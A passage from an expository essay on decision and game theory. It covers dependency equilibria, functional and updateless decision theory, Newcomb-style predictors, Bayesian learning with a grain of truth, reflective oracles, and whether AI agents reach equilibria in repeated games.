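Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since it is a Nash equilibrium. *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal, 2022) describes the Nash equilibria as the dependency equilibria of "rank one", which means that the players' acts are statistically independent. Many other dependency equilibria lie between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. If Bob cooperates 80% of the time when Ann does and 35% of the time when she defects, both her acts have an expected payoff of 2.4, and the same can hold for Bob. Varying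 these percentages gives equilibria in which both players expect any payoff from 1 to 3. *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (Spohn, 2003) singles out mutual cooperation as the Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other is better for one player without being worse for the other. But this doesn't give Ann any reason to believe that Bob's choice depends on hers.

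Spohn and Radzvilas point out in *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* that when players' choices are causally independent, game theorists usually infer that neither choice is evidence about the other. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012), Spohn uses the difference between deciding and acting to explain how two acts can depend on each other without one causing the other. He illustrates this difference with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle.

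A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, you will get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, because the scan will be over. If you foresee this tonight, it seems you can't form the intention.

Spohn includes the decision in the causal model as a separate event from the act, and calls such a model *reflexive*. A firm decision made tonight causes both the scan result and the drinking, so you should compare decisions by everything they cause. Deciding to drink brings $10,000 and a few bad hours, and deciding not to brings neither. So you decide to drink, and at noon you drink without reconsidering. Similarly, if a decision to take one box causes both the act and the prediction, a causal reasoner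 should decide to take one box.

One objection is that people in Newcomb's problem start deliberating only when they are at the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn answers that a rational person was committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating, much as she already had a view about whether there are polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a long-held view and change their minds, as they are invited to do in Newcomb's problem.

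In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' decisions would have to influence each other or have a common cause before either player acts. This is plausible for partners who have had years to form an opinion of each other, but not for strangers.

### When everyone foresees the outcome

Spohn's players choose without seeing each other's moves. In *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium*, Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy (2015) consider games in which players take turns, see all earlier moves, and are never indifferent between two outcomes. In one example, Peter first decides whether to cooperate with Mary. If he refuses, both get 0. If he cooperates, Mary can cooperate too, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives her 2 and him −1.

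Game theorists usually solve such games by *backward induction*, which starts from the last move. Mary would cheat, since that gets her 2 instead of 1. Peter foresees this and refuses, so both get 0, although both would have preferred 1.

Fourny and colleagues instead assume that the game has one solution and that all the players foresee it. They then ask which outcomes the players would still bring about after foreseeing them. If Peter foresaw that Mary would cheat him, he would refuse to cooperate and get 0 rather than −1. Foreseeing that outcome would therefore prevent it, so it cannot be the solution. Of the two remaining outcomes, Peter prefers the one where both cooperate, so he cooperates. Mary knows that he would not have cooperated if she were going to cheat, and she cooperates too. This outcome is a fixed point, since players who foresee it will bring it about.

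They prove that every finite game of this kind has exactly one Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players. This equilibrium differs most from backward induction in a game where a referee adds dollars to a pot one at a time. Two players take turns deciding whether to take the pot, which ends the game, or leave it to grow. Under backward induction, the first player takes the first dollar. In a version where the player who doesn't take the pot also gets more the longer the game lasts, both players could do better by waiting, so the game cannot end at the first dollar in a Perfect Prediction Equilibrium.

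A player using backward induction treats earlier moves as fixed and has to consider what people would do in positions the game never reaches. In a Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, a player instead supposes that if she moved differently, the earlier players would have foreseen it and moved differently too. Fourny and colleagues stress that her move does not cause theirs. They regard both ways of reasoning as rational, and compare backward induction to two-boxing and the alternative to one-boxing.

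Their method works only with perfect foresight. Suppose instead that Peter predicts Mary correctly with probability r, and cooperates only if he expects her to. If Mary always cooperates, she averages r, and if she always cheats, she averages 2 × (1 − r). Always cooperating is therefore better when r is above 2/3. But once Mary has seen Peter cooperate, she knows she will get 2 by cheating and 1 by cooperating. Under both the causal and the evidential formula, she should then cheat, even when r is high enough that people who always cheat do worse on average.

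### Choosing before the evidence comes in

In 2009, Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that an agent in Mary's position should not update on what she has seen before she chooses. His *updateless decision theory* compares policies rather than single acts. If w stands for a way the world might be, and P for the agent's credences before she has observed anything, a policy π has the value

V(π) = Σ P(w) × U(the outcome in w if she follows π)

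Mary finds the policy with the highest value, then does what it prescribes for what she has seen. The credences P stay fixed. When she compares policies, she varies her response to every observation and everything else that depends on her policy, including other people's predictions of it. If Peter predicts correctly 90% of the time, a policy of cooperating is worth 0.9 to her and a policy of cheating is worth 0.2, so she cooperates.

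Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a closely related theory, *functional decision theory*, which Soares later defended with the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein. The agent thinks of her decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks what would happen if it gave one output rather than another. She varies everything that depends on this output, including her act and any accurate model of her that a predictor has used. She holds everything else fixed, even facts correlated with her act.

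In Newcomb's problem, the functional theory gives the same values as the evidential formula, because a predictor who has modelled the agent's decision procedure correctly will have foreseen its output. The two theories differ in the *smoking lesion* problem. Susan enjoys smoking, which is harmless in this story, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, so by a simple evidential calculation she should not smoke. But the output of her decision procedure doesn't affect whether she has the lesion, so under the functional theory, as under the causal one, she may as well smoke.

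| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| The same, but she can see the million | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain, unless she has already noticed the urge to smoke | Smoke |
| Death in Damascus, with a costly journey | Neither city is stable | Stay | Stay |

In Death in Damascus, a functional reasoner notes that Death's book lists whichever city his procedure picks. A perfectly reliable Death will find him in either city, so he stays in Damascus and saves the fare to Aleppo.

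A forum post, *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step*, compares this with the equilibrium that Joyce recommends to causal reasoners. Survival is worth $1,000 and the journey costs $1. At the equilibrium, the man goes to Aleppo with probability 999/2000 and values his prospects at $499.50. In fact he will certainly die, after spending an average of about 50 cents on travel. He would also buy a $1 ticket that paid $11 if he survived, because he thinks he has an even chance of surviving, and he would lose the dollar every time.

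The post then considers a slight variant in which the man names a number x and a random device sends him to Aleppo with probability x. Death foresees both the number and the device's result, so naming x is worth −x, and the man should name 0 and stay. The post argues that moving the randomness outside his head should make no causal difference, and that the equilibrium approach is therefore unstable. A strict causal reasoner would reject the value −x, because he would hold Death's location fixed while comparing numbers. The post replies that the equilibrium approach already lets the man's beliefs about Death follow his beliefs about himself, so holding Death's location fixed here would be arbitrary.

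Someone choosing a policy also has to ask why Death warned him. Suppose that a fatal accident awaits the man in Damascus one day in a thousand, and in Aleppo equally often. Death warns him only if he will still die after being warned. If he always stays in Damascus when warned, only the accidents there kill him. If he always flees to Aleppo, the accidents in both cities kill him, because Death's warnings send him to the ones in Aleppo, and he gets no warning of the ones in Damascus, since it would save him. Staying therefore halves his risk.

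But if Death spares anyone whom a warning would save, the two policies are equally dangerous. The man would do better to spend the day in a good hospital whenever Death warns him, since fewer accidents would be fatal there. The original story doesn't include Death's rule, so an updateless reasoner needs credences about what that rule is before he can choose.

### Three objections

Critics of the functional theory ask what it means to suppose that a procedure gives a different output. If the procedure always picks one box, the claim that it picks two is false in the same way as 7 + 5 = 13, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. There is no agreed account of which other facts to change along with the output. Defenders reply that some cases are clear. For example, if a calculator showed a different answer to a sum, another calculator of the same type working out the same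 sum would show that answer too.

They can also point out that causal theorists have unsettled questions too. Spohn notes that there is no agreed version of causal decision theory, because we don't understand causation and its relation to probability well enough. This reply has some force, but causal theorists at least agree about most everyday cases. Functional theorists have no agreed way to decide whether a predictor's rough model of an agent counts as an instance of her procedure, and ordinary predictions depend on such models.

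The theories on which agents choose policies can also recommend giving up a sure gain. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking one box even if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, so she leaves behind $1,000 she could have taken. In a case Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he pays $10,000 to anyone who would have given him $100 on tails. It has landed tails, and he asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so an updateless reasoner pays, although she now gets nothing in return.

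Defenders answer that people with a policy of taking both boxes hardly ever see the million. That is a good reason to want to be someone who takes one box, but an agent who can already see the money may wonder why she should still act on that reason. The transparent version also has a difficulty that the original lacks, because her policy can depend on what she sees:

| Policy | Prediction that would come true |
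|---|---|
| Take one box whatever she sees | "One box" |
| Take both whatever she sees | "Both boxes" |
| Take one if she sees the million, otherwise both | Either |
| Take both if she sees the million, otherwise one | Neither |

Neal concludes from the last two policies that the problem isn't entirely coherent. With the third, the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000 depending on which of two self-fulfilling predictions the predictor makes. With the fourth, no predictor can predict her choice correctly. An updateless reasoner can't value either policy without knowing how the predictor handles agents who follow it.

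A further objection arises when two people each choose a policy in anticipation of the other's. In the game of chicken, Ann reasons that if she has a policy of always driving on and Bob foresees it, he will do best to swerve, and she will get 7. Bob can reason the same way, and if both adopt this policy, they crash and get 0. Each treats the other's choice as a response to their own, and nothing in the theory determines who is responding to whom. Players who run the same procedure avoid this problem because they know that their outputs will match. They compare swerving together, worth 6, with crashing together, and swerve. In a Perfect Prediction Equilibrium, the rules of the game fix the order of moves. Two different reasoners who choose at the same time have neither a shared procedure nor a fixed order of moves.

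### How would a real predictor work?

Philosophers usually don't explain how the predictor in Newcomb's problem works. Neal argues that a real person with enough money and few scruples could play the role. The predictor would sort people into categories, using facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have studied philosophy. He would run trials with real money to learn what people in each category choose, and would lie to them about how accurate he is.

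In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% do. By randomising some of his predictions, the predictor can be right about 77% of those who take one box and 77% of those who take both. That accuracy is far above the evidential threshold of 50.05%.

The evidential formula's advice depends on how much the participant knows. If she knows her category and how often the predictor expects people in it to take one box, her choice gives her no further evidence about the opaque box. The evidential formula then gives the same advice as the causal one, which is to take both boxes. If she knows only that the predictor is 77% accurate, the evidential formula recommends taking one box. An evidential reasoner may therefore prefer not to learn her category. In Neal's example, the predictor puts the million in the box for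 about 31% of people. A typical participant who learned her category and took both boxes could expect about $312,000, whereas taking one box without knowing her category has an evidential value of $770,000.

Neal thinks she should take both boxes either way, and supports this with a simpler case. A predictor makes the same prediction for everyone, and puts in the million if most of the population takes one box. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, but not which. If a participant sees herself as typical, her taking one box is evidence that the million is there. Yet either everyone finds the million or nobody does, and those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal argues that sorting people into several categories only makes the causal links harder to see.

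The functional theory has no clear answer for predictors that rely on statistics about other people. These predictors have not modelled the agent's procedure, but some of the people in their statistics may reason much as she does, and nobody has said how similar the reasoning must be to count as the same procedure.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks a different question about the predictor's method. Suppose a policy-maker could teach everyone the same decision theory. Which theory would make them richest? Let x be the $1,000 and z the $1,000,000. Let Δ be the amount by which teaching the causal theory rather than the evidential one raises the probability that the predictor expects two boxes. Causal reasoners gain x by taking both boxes and lose Δ × z on average through emptier boxes, so they do better when

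Δ < x/z = 0.001

If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, teaching people a theory does not affect his predictions, so Δ is 0 and the causal theory does better. If he can detect the theory from their brain activity or body language, Δ may be close to 1, and the evidential theory does much better. The calculation assumes that people have correct beliefs about the population and that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential reasoners to take one box.

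A causal theorist can accept all of this. The policy-maker acts before the prediction, so her teaching can cause the million to be in the box. She could consistently teach everyone else the evidential theory and then take both boxes herself.

Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99%, would require the predictor to simulate a person's thoughts in detail. That is far beyond present technology, and may be impossible for human brains. If a detailed enough simulation would be conscious, as Neal assumes, a participant can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and cares about the real person's money in both. Taking one box rather than two then has a causal value of

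½ × (−1,000) + ½ × 1,000,000 = 499,500

and even a causal reasoner should take one box. She need not think the two equally likely, because a credence of about 0.1% that she is the simulation is enough. But if she would not care about the real person's money as a simulation, the argument fails and the causal theory again favors both boxes.

Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the majority's choice. The best plan is then to take one box with a probability of about 99.98%, and both boxes otherwise. This earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box, because the real person sometimes takes the extra $1,000 while most of the simulations take one box. The gain is trivial, but it depends on the copies sometimes choosing differently, so an agent who assumed that all her copies must make the same choice would miss it.

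## Can an agent's beliefs include other agents as capable as itself?

Simulating a player in detail takes more computing power than that player has, so two equally capable players can't both predict each other this way. If they meet many times, though, they can try to learn about each other from experience, as the people in Arthur's bar did.

Suppose players repeat the same game forever and see one another's acts. A strategy specifies what to do after every possible history of play, and each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies. She updates this prior as she plays and always chooses a best response to her current beliefs, giving less weight to payoffs in later rounds. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved that under one condition, such players eventually predict each other accurately and play something close to a Nash equilibrium.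 Each player must know her own payoffs but need not know the others' payoffs or believe that the other players are rational.

The condition is *absolute continuity*. Let μ be the true probabilities of events in the course of play, given the players' actual strategies, and let μᵢ be the probabilities that player i assigns to them. For every event E,

if μ(E) > 0, then μᵢ(E) > 0

so she never gives probability zero to something that has a real chance of happening. The theorem then says that for any positive number ε, however small, there will almost surely come a time after which play is within ε of what an ε-Nash equilibrium would produce. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing her strategy.

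The simplest way to meet the condition is for each player's beliefs to contain a *grain of truth*. In a version of the theorem for two players, Kalai and Lehrer define this as assigning some positive probability to the strategy that the opponent has actually chosen. If this prior probability is w, the player's probability for any history is at least w times the true one. Large mistakes would keep shrinking that ratio, so she can't go on making them. In a game with two acts, the expected number of rounds in which her forecast is wrong by at least d is no more than

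ln(1/w) / (2d²)

If w is one in a thousand, she can expect to be wrong by 10 percentage points or more in at most about 345 rounds.

Beliefs that are nearly right can still violate absolute continuity. Suppose player 2 tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies, and player 1 is certain that the coin lands heads 51% of the time. In the long run it will land heads 50% of the time, an event she gives probability zero. She will show heads in every round and never revise her belief.

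The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will reach. They approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, which usually has many more equilibria than a single round. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium* (1995) shows that absolute continuity doesn't rule out any observable behavior that is consistent with Nash equilibrium in the long run.

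### Why a grain of truth is hard to secure

A player's beliefs are about her opponent's strategy, which is a best response to his own beliefs. For both players' beliefs to have a grain of truth, the strategies they consider possible must include the best responses to those beliefs.

Small classes of strategies can have this property. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the class cooperates until round t or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The value of t varies between strategies and may be infinite. A player who is sure that her partner has a strategy of this kind will cooperate until he seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect before he does. Once either has defected, she expects only defection and does best to defect too. Her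 best response is therefore also in the class, whatever her prior. Two such players will either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

This no longer holds if we add tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. A player whose partner might be using tit-for-tat may want to defect at some point and then cooperate again to see whether he forgives her. No strategy in the enlarged class does this, because tit-for-tat never defects first and the others never cooperate again after a defection.

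Players whose beliefs lack a grain of truth may never learn to predict each other, even if the pattern is simple. Suppose that each player in matching pennies thinks the other is tossing a coin with an unknown bias, considers every bias equally likely, and doesn't consider that the other might be learning. After seeing k heads in n rounds, her credence in heads on the next round is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Player 1 shows the face that player 2 has shown more often, player 2 shows the face that player 1 has shown less often, and both show heads if there is a tie. Player 2 then shows heads once, tails five times, heads nine times, and so on in ever longer runs. After eight heads in a row, player 1 is still only 62.5% confident of a ninth. Over time each player's credence in heads approaches one half, although a short program could predict every move.

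An agent can't avoid this by considering every possible strategy, because there are uncountably many and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many. A prior can cover all the computable strategies, since there are countably many of them, but a best response to such a prior is generally not computable. This is why the beliefs of Hutter's AIXI don't include a second AIXI. As Leike and colleagues put it, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two players can't each be more powerful than the other.

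### Two impossibility results

In 1997 and 2005 the economist John Nachbar proved that for many games no class of strategies can have everything one would want. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, list four properties that cannot all hold:

- Learnability: each player learns to predict the other's acts.
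- Caution and symmetry: if a strategy is in the class, so are simple modifications of it, such as the strategy that swaps heads and tails.
- Purity: every strategy in the class that randomises has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only ever picks acts that the original picks with a probability above some fixed positive number.
- Consistency: each player always has a best response in the class, or something very close to one.

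The result covers repeated games that meet two conditions. No act is always at least as good as the others, and a player who had to reveal her act in advance would do worse than one who knew the odds of her opponent's choice. Matching pennies meets both conditions. If a win pays 1 and a loss pays 0, a player who reveals her coin first is guaranteed only 0, while a player who knows the odds of her opponent's choice can always expect at least 1/2.

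The core of the argument is easiest to see for deterministic strategies in matching pennies. Suppose s is player 1's best response to her beliefs. Player 2 could use a simple modification of s that works out which face s will show in each round and shows the other. By learnability, player 1 comes to predict this. She then knows that s is about to lose the round, so s is not her best response after all. Purity extends the argument to players who randomise, because it supplies a deterministic strategy for the opponent to counter.

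Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, found another obstacle. When players are uncertain about each other's payoffs, there are some games in which perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

Matching pennies with slightly altered payoffs shows how this can happen. Before the first round, each player privately receives a small bonus or penalty δ for showing heads, drawn from a continuous range such as −0.01 to 0.01. It stays the same in every round. If player 1's credence that player 2 will show heads is q, and she cares only about the current round, then

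heads is worth q + δ

tails is worth 1 − q

She is indifferent only if q is exactly (1 − δ)/2, which is 0.495 when δ is 0.01. Her prior and her learning rule fix one value of q for each finite history of play. There are countably many finite histories, so the chance that δ makes her indifferent after any of them is zero. One face is therefore strictly better for her in every round. The same is true of player 2, so neither player ever randomises. If each also learned to predict the other, both would know which faces were about to appear, and one player would prefer to switch.

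Without the bonuses, the players could be exactly indifferent and show each face half the time. Foster and Young's result suggests that this depends on a coincidence that almost any small change in the payoffs would remove.

### A predictor that may answer at random

Randomising also avoids the diagonal argument, in which a program does the opposite of its predictor's answer. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines a predictor that may answer at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would make itself false.

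In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult about questions they may be unable to settle themselves. The best-known one reports whether an ordinary program, meaning one that doesn't consult an oracle, will ever halt. It doesn't help players predict each other, because a player who consults it is no longer an ordinary program.

A reflective oracle, O, answers questions about programs that may consult O themselves. The programs can also toss coins with any rational probability of heads. A question is a pair (M, p), where M is a program that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1, and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. Roughly, it asks whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. O is reflective if it meets these conditions for every such question:

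- If M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p, then O answers 1.
- If M outputs 1 with a probability less than p, then O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer, at random and with any odds.

The probabilities are those M has when it runs with O itself. Any randomness in O's answer is independent of its earlier answers.

Take a program D that queries O about the pair (D, ½) and outputs the opposite of the answer. (Programs can be written to have access to their own code.) If O answers 1 with probability x, then D outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

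- If 1 − x is greater than ½, O must answer 1, so x is 1 and 1 − x is 0. That is a contradiction.
- If 1 − x is less than ½, O must answer 0, so x is 0 and 1 − x is 1. That is also a contradiction.
- So 1 − x is exactly ½, and O answers 1 half the time.

The odds depend on the number in D's query. If that number were 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give 1 − x = 0.7, so O would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3.

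The oracle still gives information about D. It always answers 1 when asked about (D, 0.49) and 0 when asked about (D, 0.51). A program can find another program's odds to any precision by repeatedly halving the range.

A program C that outputs whatever O answers about (C, ½) has the opposite difficulty. O would be right whether it always answered 1, always answered 0, or gave each answer half the time. Many reflective oracles therefore exist, and they can give different answers about programs like C, much as "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" can each come true if people believe it.

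### Why reflective oracles exist

The proof that reflective oracles exist is another fixed-point argument. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a candidate oracle by two lists of numbers. One gives the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question (M, p). The other gives the probability that each program M outputs 1. Call these query(M, p) and eval(M). Starting from any guess at both lists, one can revise them as follows:

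1. Set query(M, p) to 1 if eval(M) is above p, and to 0 if it is below p. If they are equal, allow any number from 0 to 1.
2. For each program, look only at its first step. If it is an ordinary calculation, set eval(M) to the value already listed for the program in its next state. If it is a coin toss or a question to the oracle, average the values for the two possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. If the program halts, set eval(M) to its output.

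A guess describes a reflective oracle if it is one of its own permitted revisions. Step 1 can permit many revisions of the same guess, so the proof that such a guess exists uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem rather than Brouwer's, which covers only rules that give each guess a single revision. The proof needs a version of Kakutani's theorem that allows infinitely many dimensions. One condition of the theorem is that if a sequence of guesses approaches a limit, and permitted revisions of those guesses also approach a limit, then the second limit is a permitted revision of the first.

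The oracle's freedom to answer anything in a tie guarantees this. In the election where a candidate's share dropped from 58% to 52% once the forecast reached 55%, no forecast was correct. If a forecast of exactly 55% could lead to any result between 52% and 58%, then 55% would be a correct forecast. In the same way, the oracle's random answers in a tie fill in the jumps in its answers.

### Causal reasoners who consult the oracle

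Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build an agent that maximises causal expected utility. The agent describes its environment as a program, which can contain other agents of the same kind. Suppose that it has two acts, 0 and 1, and that utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let EU(a) be the expected utility if the agent's output were a and the other agents' programs ran as usual. A program E outputs 1 with probability

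[EU(1) − EU(0) + 1] / 2

which is above one half exactly when act 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle about (E, ½) and does whatever the answer is. No agent has to simulate another to the end, so the regress that trapped Holmes's and Moriarty's programs doesn't arise. An agent with more acts can compare them in pairs, keeping the better one each time.

In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 show heads. If 1 stands for heads, player 1's program E outputs 1 with probability

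[q − (1 − q) + 1] / 2 = q

and player 2's does so with probability 1 − p. Player 1 therefore shows heads if q is above one half, and player 2 shows heads if p is below one half. These rules are compatible only if p and q are both exactly one half.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove the general result that the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions reflectively. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it.

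This partly resolves an old puzzle about mixed strategies: why an indifferent player should choose one set of odds over another. These agents still have no preference among odds, but the oracle sets the odds, because other odds would make some of its answers false. The theory also treats opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, as Kadane and Larkey wanted, though the agents' beliefs come from the oracle rather than from evidence.

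The agents remain causal reasoners, so two identical agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma will both defect.

### A class that contains its own best responses

So far these agents know one another's programs. Leike and colleagues use the oracle for agents who have to learn what the others do. They construct a large class of strategies with a grain of truth in four steps:

1. List all the programs that can toss coins and consult a given reflective oracle. Each describes a way for an environment, including any other agents in it, to behave.
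2. Some of these programs may run forever without producing an output, so their probabilities add up to less than 1. Let the oracle distribute the missing probability.
3. Give every program on the list a positive prior probability, for example by giving shorter programs more weight. A program with access to the oracle can compute the resulting average prediction, so this prediction is itself on the list.
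4. Find the best response to this prediction by asking the oracle which act has the higher expected utility, letting its random answers break exact ties. This too needs only a program that consults the oracle.

A Bayesian agent of this kind therefore gives positive probability to environments containing other agents of the same kind. The class also includes every computable strategy, so an agent need not assume that all the others are as sophisticated as it is.

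Leike and colleagues said that convergence in known repeated games followed from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. Wyeth and colleagues think this had not been fully proved, and they supply the missing construction. They also correct the claim that each player must know that the others are Bayesian. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about the future eventually come close to showing each face half the time, even though a Bayesian has no prior reason to randomise.

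Nachbar's result doesn't apply because the class lacks purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the act that the t-th program on the list is more likely to choose, and then chooses the other act. Any deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, say at number 50. In round 50, the oracle correctly identifies that strategy's act, and the new strategy avoids it. So no deterministic strategy in the class can always choose acts that the new one might choose. A Bayesian player always has deterministic best responses, but these can lie outside the class while a randomising best response lies inside it.

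Wyeth and colleagues' theorem avoids Foster and Young's result in a different way. It covers only computable payoffs, while Foster and Young draw payoffs from a continuous range, in which almost every number is uncomputable. The oracle also fills in the missing probabilities of programs that don't halt, which can shift players' beliefs enough to make two acts exactly equal in value.

This is a legitimate answer, but it doesn't show that exact indifference would be common among ordinary learners. The oracle produces the coincidence that Foster and Young considered too unlikely. Someone who doubts that real players share anything like an oracle can accept both theorems and still expect those players to mispredict each other.

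### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough to ensure that players approach an equilibrium when they also have to learn what game they are playing. In an example from Leike and colleagues, both players give positive probability to the truth and maximise expected utility. Player 1 repeatedly shows heads, heads, tails, while player 2 always shows heads, so player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one third. Either could win every round against the other's fixed pattern. But each starts out nearly certain that departing from their own pattern would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither ever tries, and they never approach an equilibrium.

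The remedy is *Thompson sampling*. An agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, with probability equal to its current credence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. Then it updates and picks again. Eventually it tries acts that an expected utility maximiser would have avoided as too risky. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent does this, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1.

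The game can be any computable one, including a single endless game that never repeats. The agents need not know at first that other agents exist. But they don't necessarily learn what would have happened after moves nobody made, so their strategies may be poor responses to histories that never occur.

Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to any finite number of acts, and the set of acts can differ between players. They also find that Thompson sampling needs a stricter prior than a Bayesian mixture does. The usual priors that favor short programs have weights adding up to less than 1, so an agent picking a hypothesis from such a prior would sometimes pick nothing and get stuck. Their proof therefore requires weights that add up to exactly 1.

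The result is awkward for expected utility theory because the agents with the guarantee in an unknown game do not maximise expected utility. They pick a hypothesis at random and act on it, ignoring everything else they consider possible.

### Agents that also predict themselves

Planning far ahead takes a lot of computation. An agent that chooses between two acts in each of 20 rounds has more than a million sequences of acts to consider. In 2023, other researchers proposed an agent called Self-AIXI, which avoids this search by learning to predict its own future acts. For each act it could take now, it estimates how well things would go if it then behaved as it expects to, and it picks the act with the best estimate.

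Levi would have no objection, because the agent predicts only its later choices, not its current one. But its beliefs have to allow for its actual behavior, which depends on those beliefs. The original proposal assumed that some class of strategies met this condition but didn't construct one. Wyeth and colleagues show that the strategies computable with a reflective oracle meet it. Nobody has proved that such an agent ends up choosing as well as one that plans in full, because the argument relies on a further technical condition that has not been shown to hold.

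*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agent itself. Such an agent predicts its actions and observations together, so its own action can be evidence about other agents. This evidential reasoning leads it to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, because it expects the copy to make the same choice. The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues, by contrast, defect in the same game.

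Spohn's dependency equilibrium also allows one player's act to be evidence about another's, but it doesn't explain why a player should treat it as evidence. Meulemans and colleagues derive this dependence from a prior that favors simple universes. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing two copies takes little more than 1,000, because the second description can refer to the first. If each extra bit halves a universe's prior probability, the universe with copies starts with an enormous advantage. Agents that are merely similar have a smaller advantage, which depends on how much shorter their joint description is than two separate ones.

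Meulemans and colleagues escape the impossibility results by adapting reflective oracles so that these agents' beliefs also contain a grain of truth. They prove that the agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each plays a best response to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its actions relate to those of others. They distinguish this from an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the agents respond to the similarities that really exist.

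The difference matters because experience can correct only some of these beliefs. An agent that always cooperates may keep believing that if it defected, its partner would defect too. If the partner would in fact cooperate anyway, nothing the agent observes will reveal the mistake. The players who never departed from their patterns were in a similar position, although here the untested belief may leave both agents better off.

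### The limits of the oracle

No program can compute a reflective oracle. If a program could, another program D′ could use it to calculate the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (D′, ½), then output 0 if this was above one half and 1 otherwise. D′ would never randomise, so the oracle would have to give a definite answer, but D′ would output the opposite of that answer.

Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, which means that a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the correct answers. Their program covers more and more questions, runs the programs they ask about for longer and longer, and backtracks when its earlier answers are inconsistent. There is no general way to tell when the estimates are close, so an agent that stopped and acted on them would have no guarantee that they were accurate enough for that particular decision.

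The assumption that everyone consults the same oracle is harder to defend. In the Stag Hunt, where both players get 3 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, one reflective oracle leads both players to A and another leads both to B. If player 1 consults the first and player 2 the second, player 1 chooses A and gets 0, while player 2 chooses B and gets 2. Each oracle is right about programs that consult it, but each player's opponent consults the other oracle.

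A shared oracle therefore largely replaces game theorists' older assumption that players expect the same equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues admit that they find a shared oracle hard to justify for players in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An agent predicting only itself also has good reason to use one oracle throughout.

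The definition of a reflective oracle also doesn't specify which equilibrium the oracle should select. One could require that no other equilibrium be better for everyone, which would select A in the Stag Hunt. But the oracle answers questions about every program, including a spectator whose utility falls whenever the players' utility rises. If the spectator counts, no equilibrium is better than another for everyone, so every equilibrium meets the requirement. One would first have to decide whose interests count in each game. Even then, no choice of oracle would lead causal reasoners to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

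### Do language models learn to play an equilibrium?

The oracle shows that beliefs with a grain of truth can exist, but real learners need to acquire such beliefs without an oracle. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) asks whether AI agents based on language models would reach a Nash equilibrium in repeated games without special training. The paper proves a theorem about agents with certain abilities and reports a set of tests on one model.

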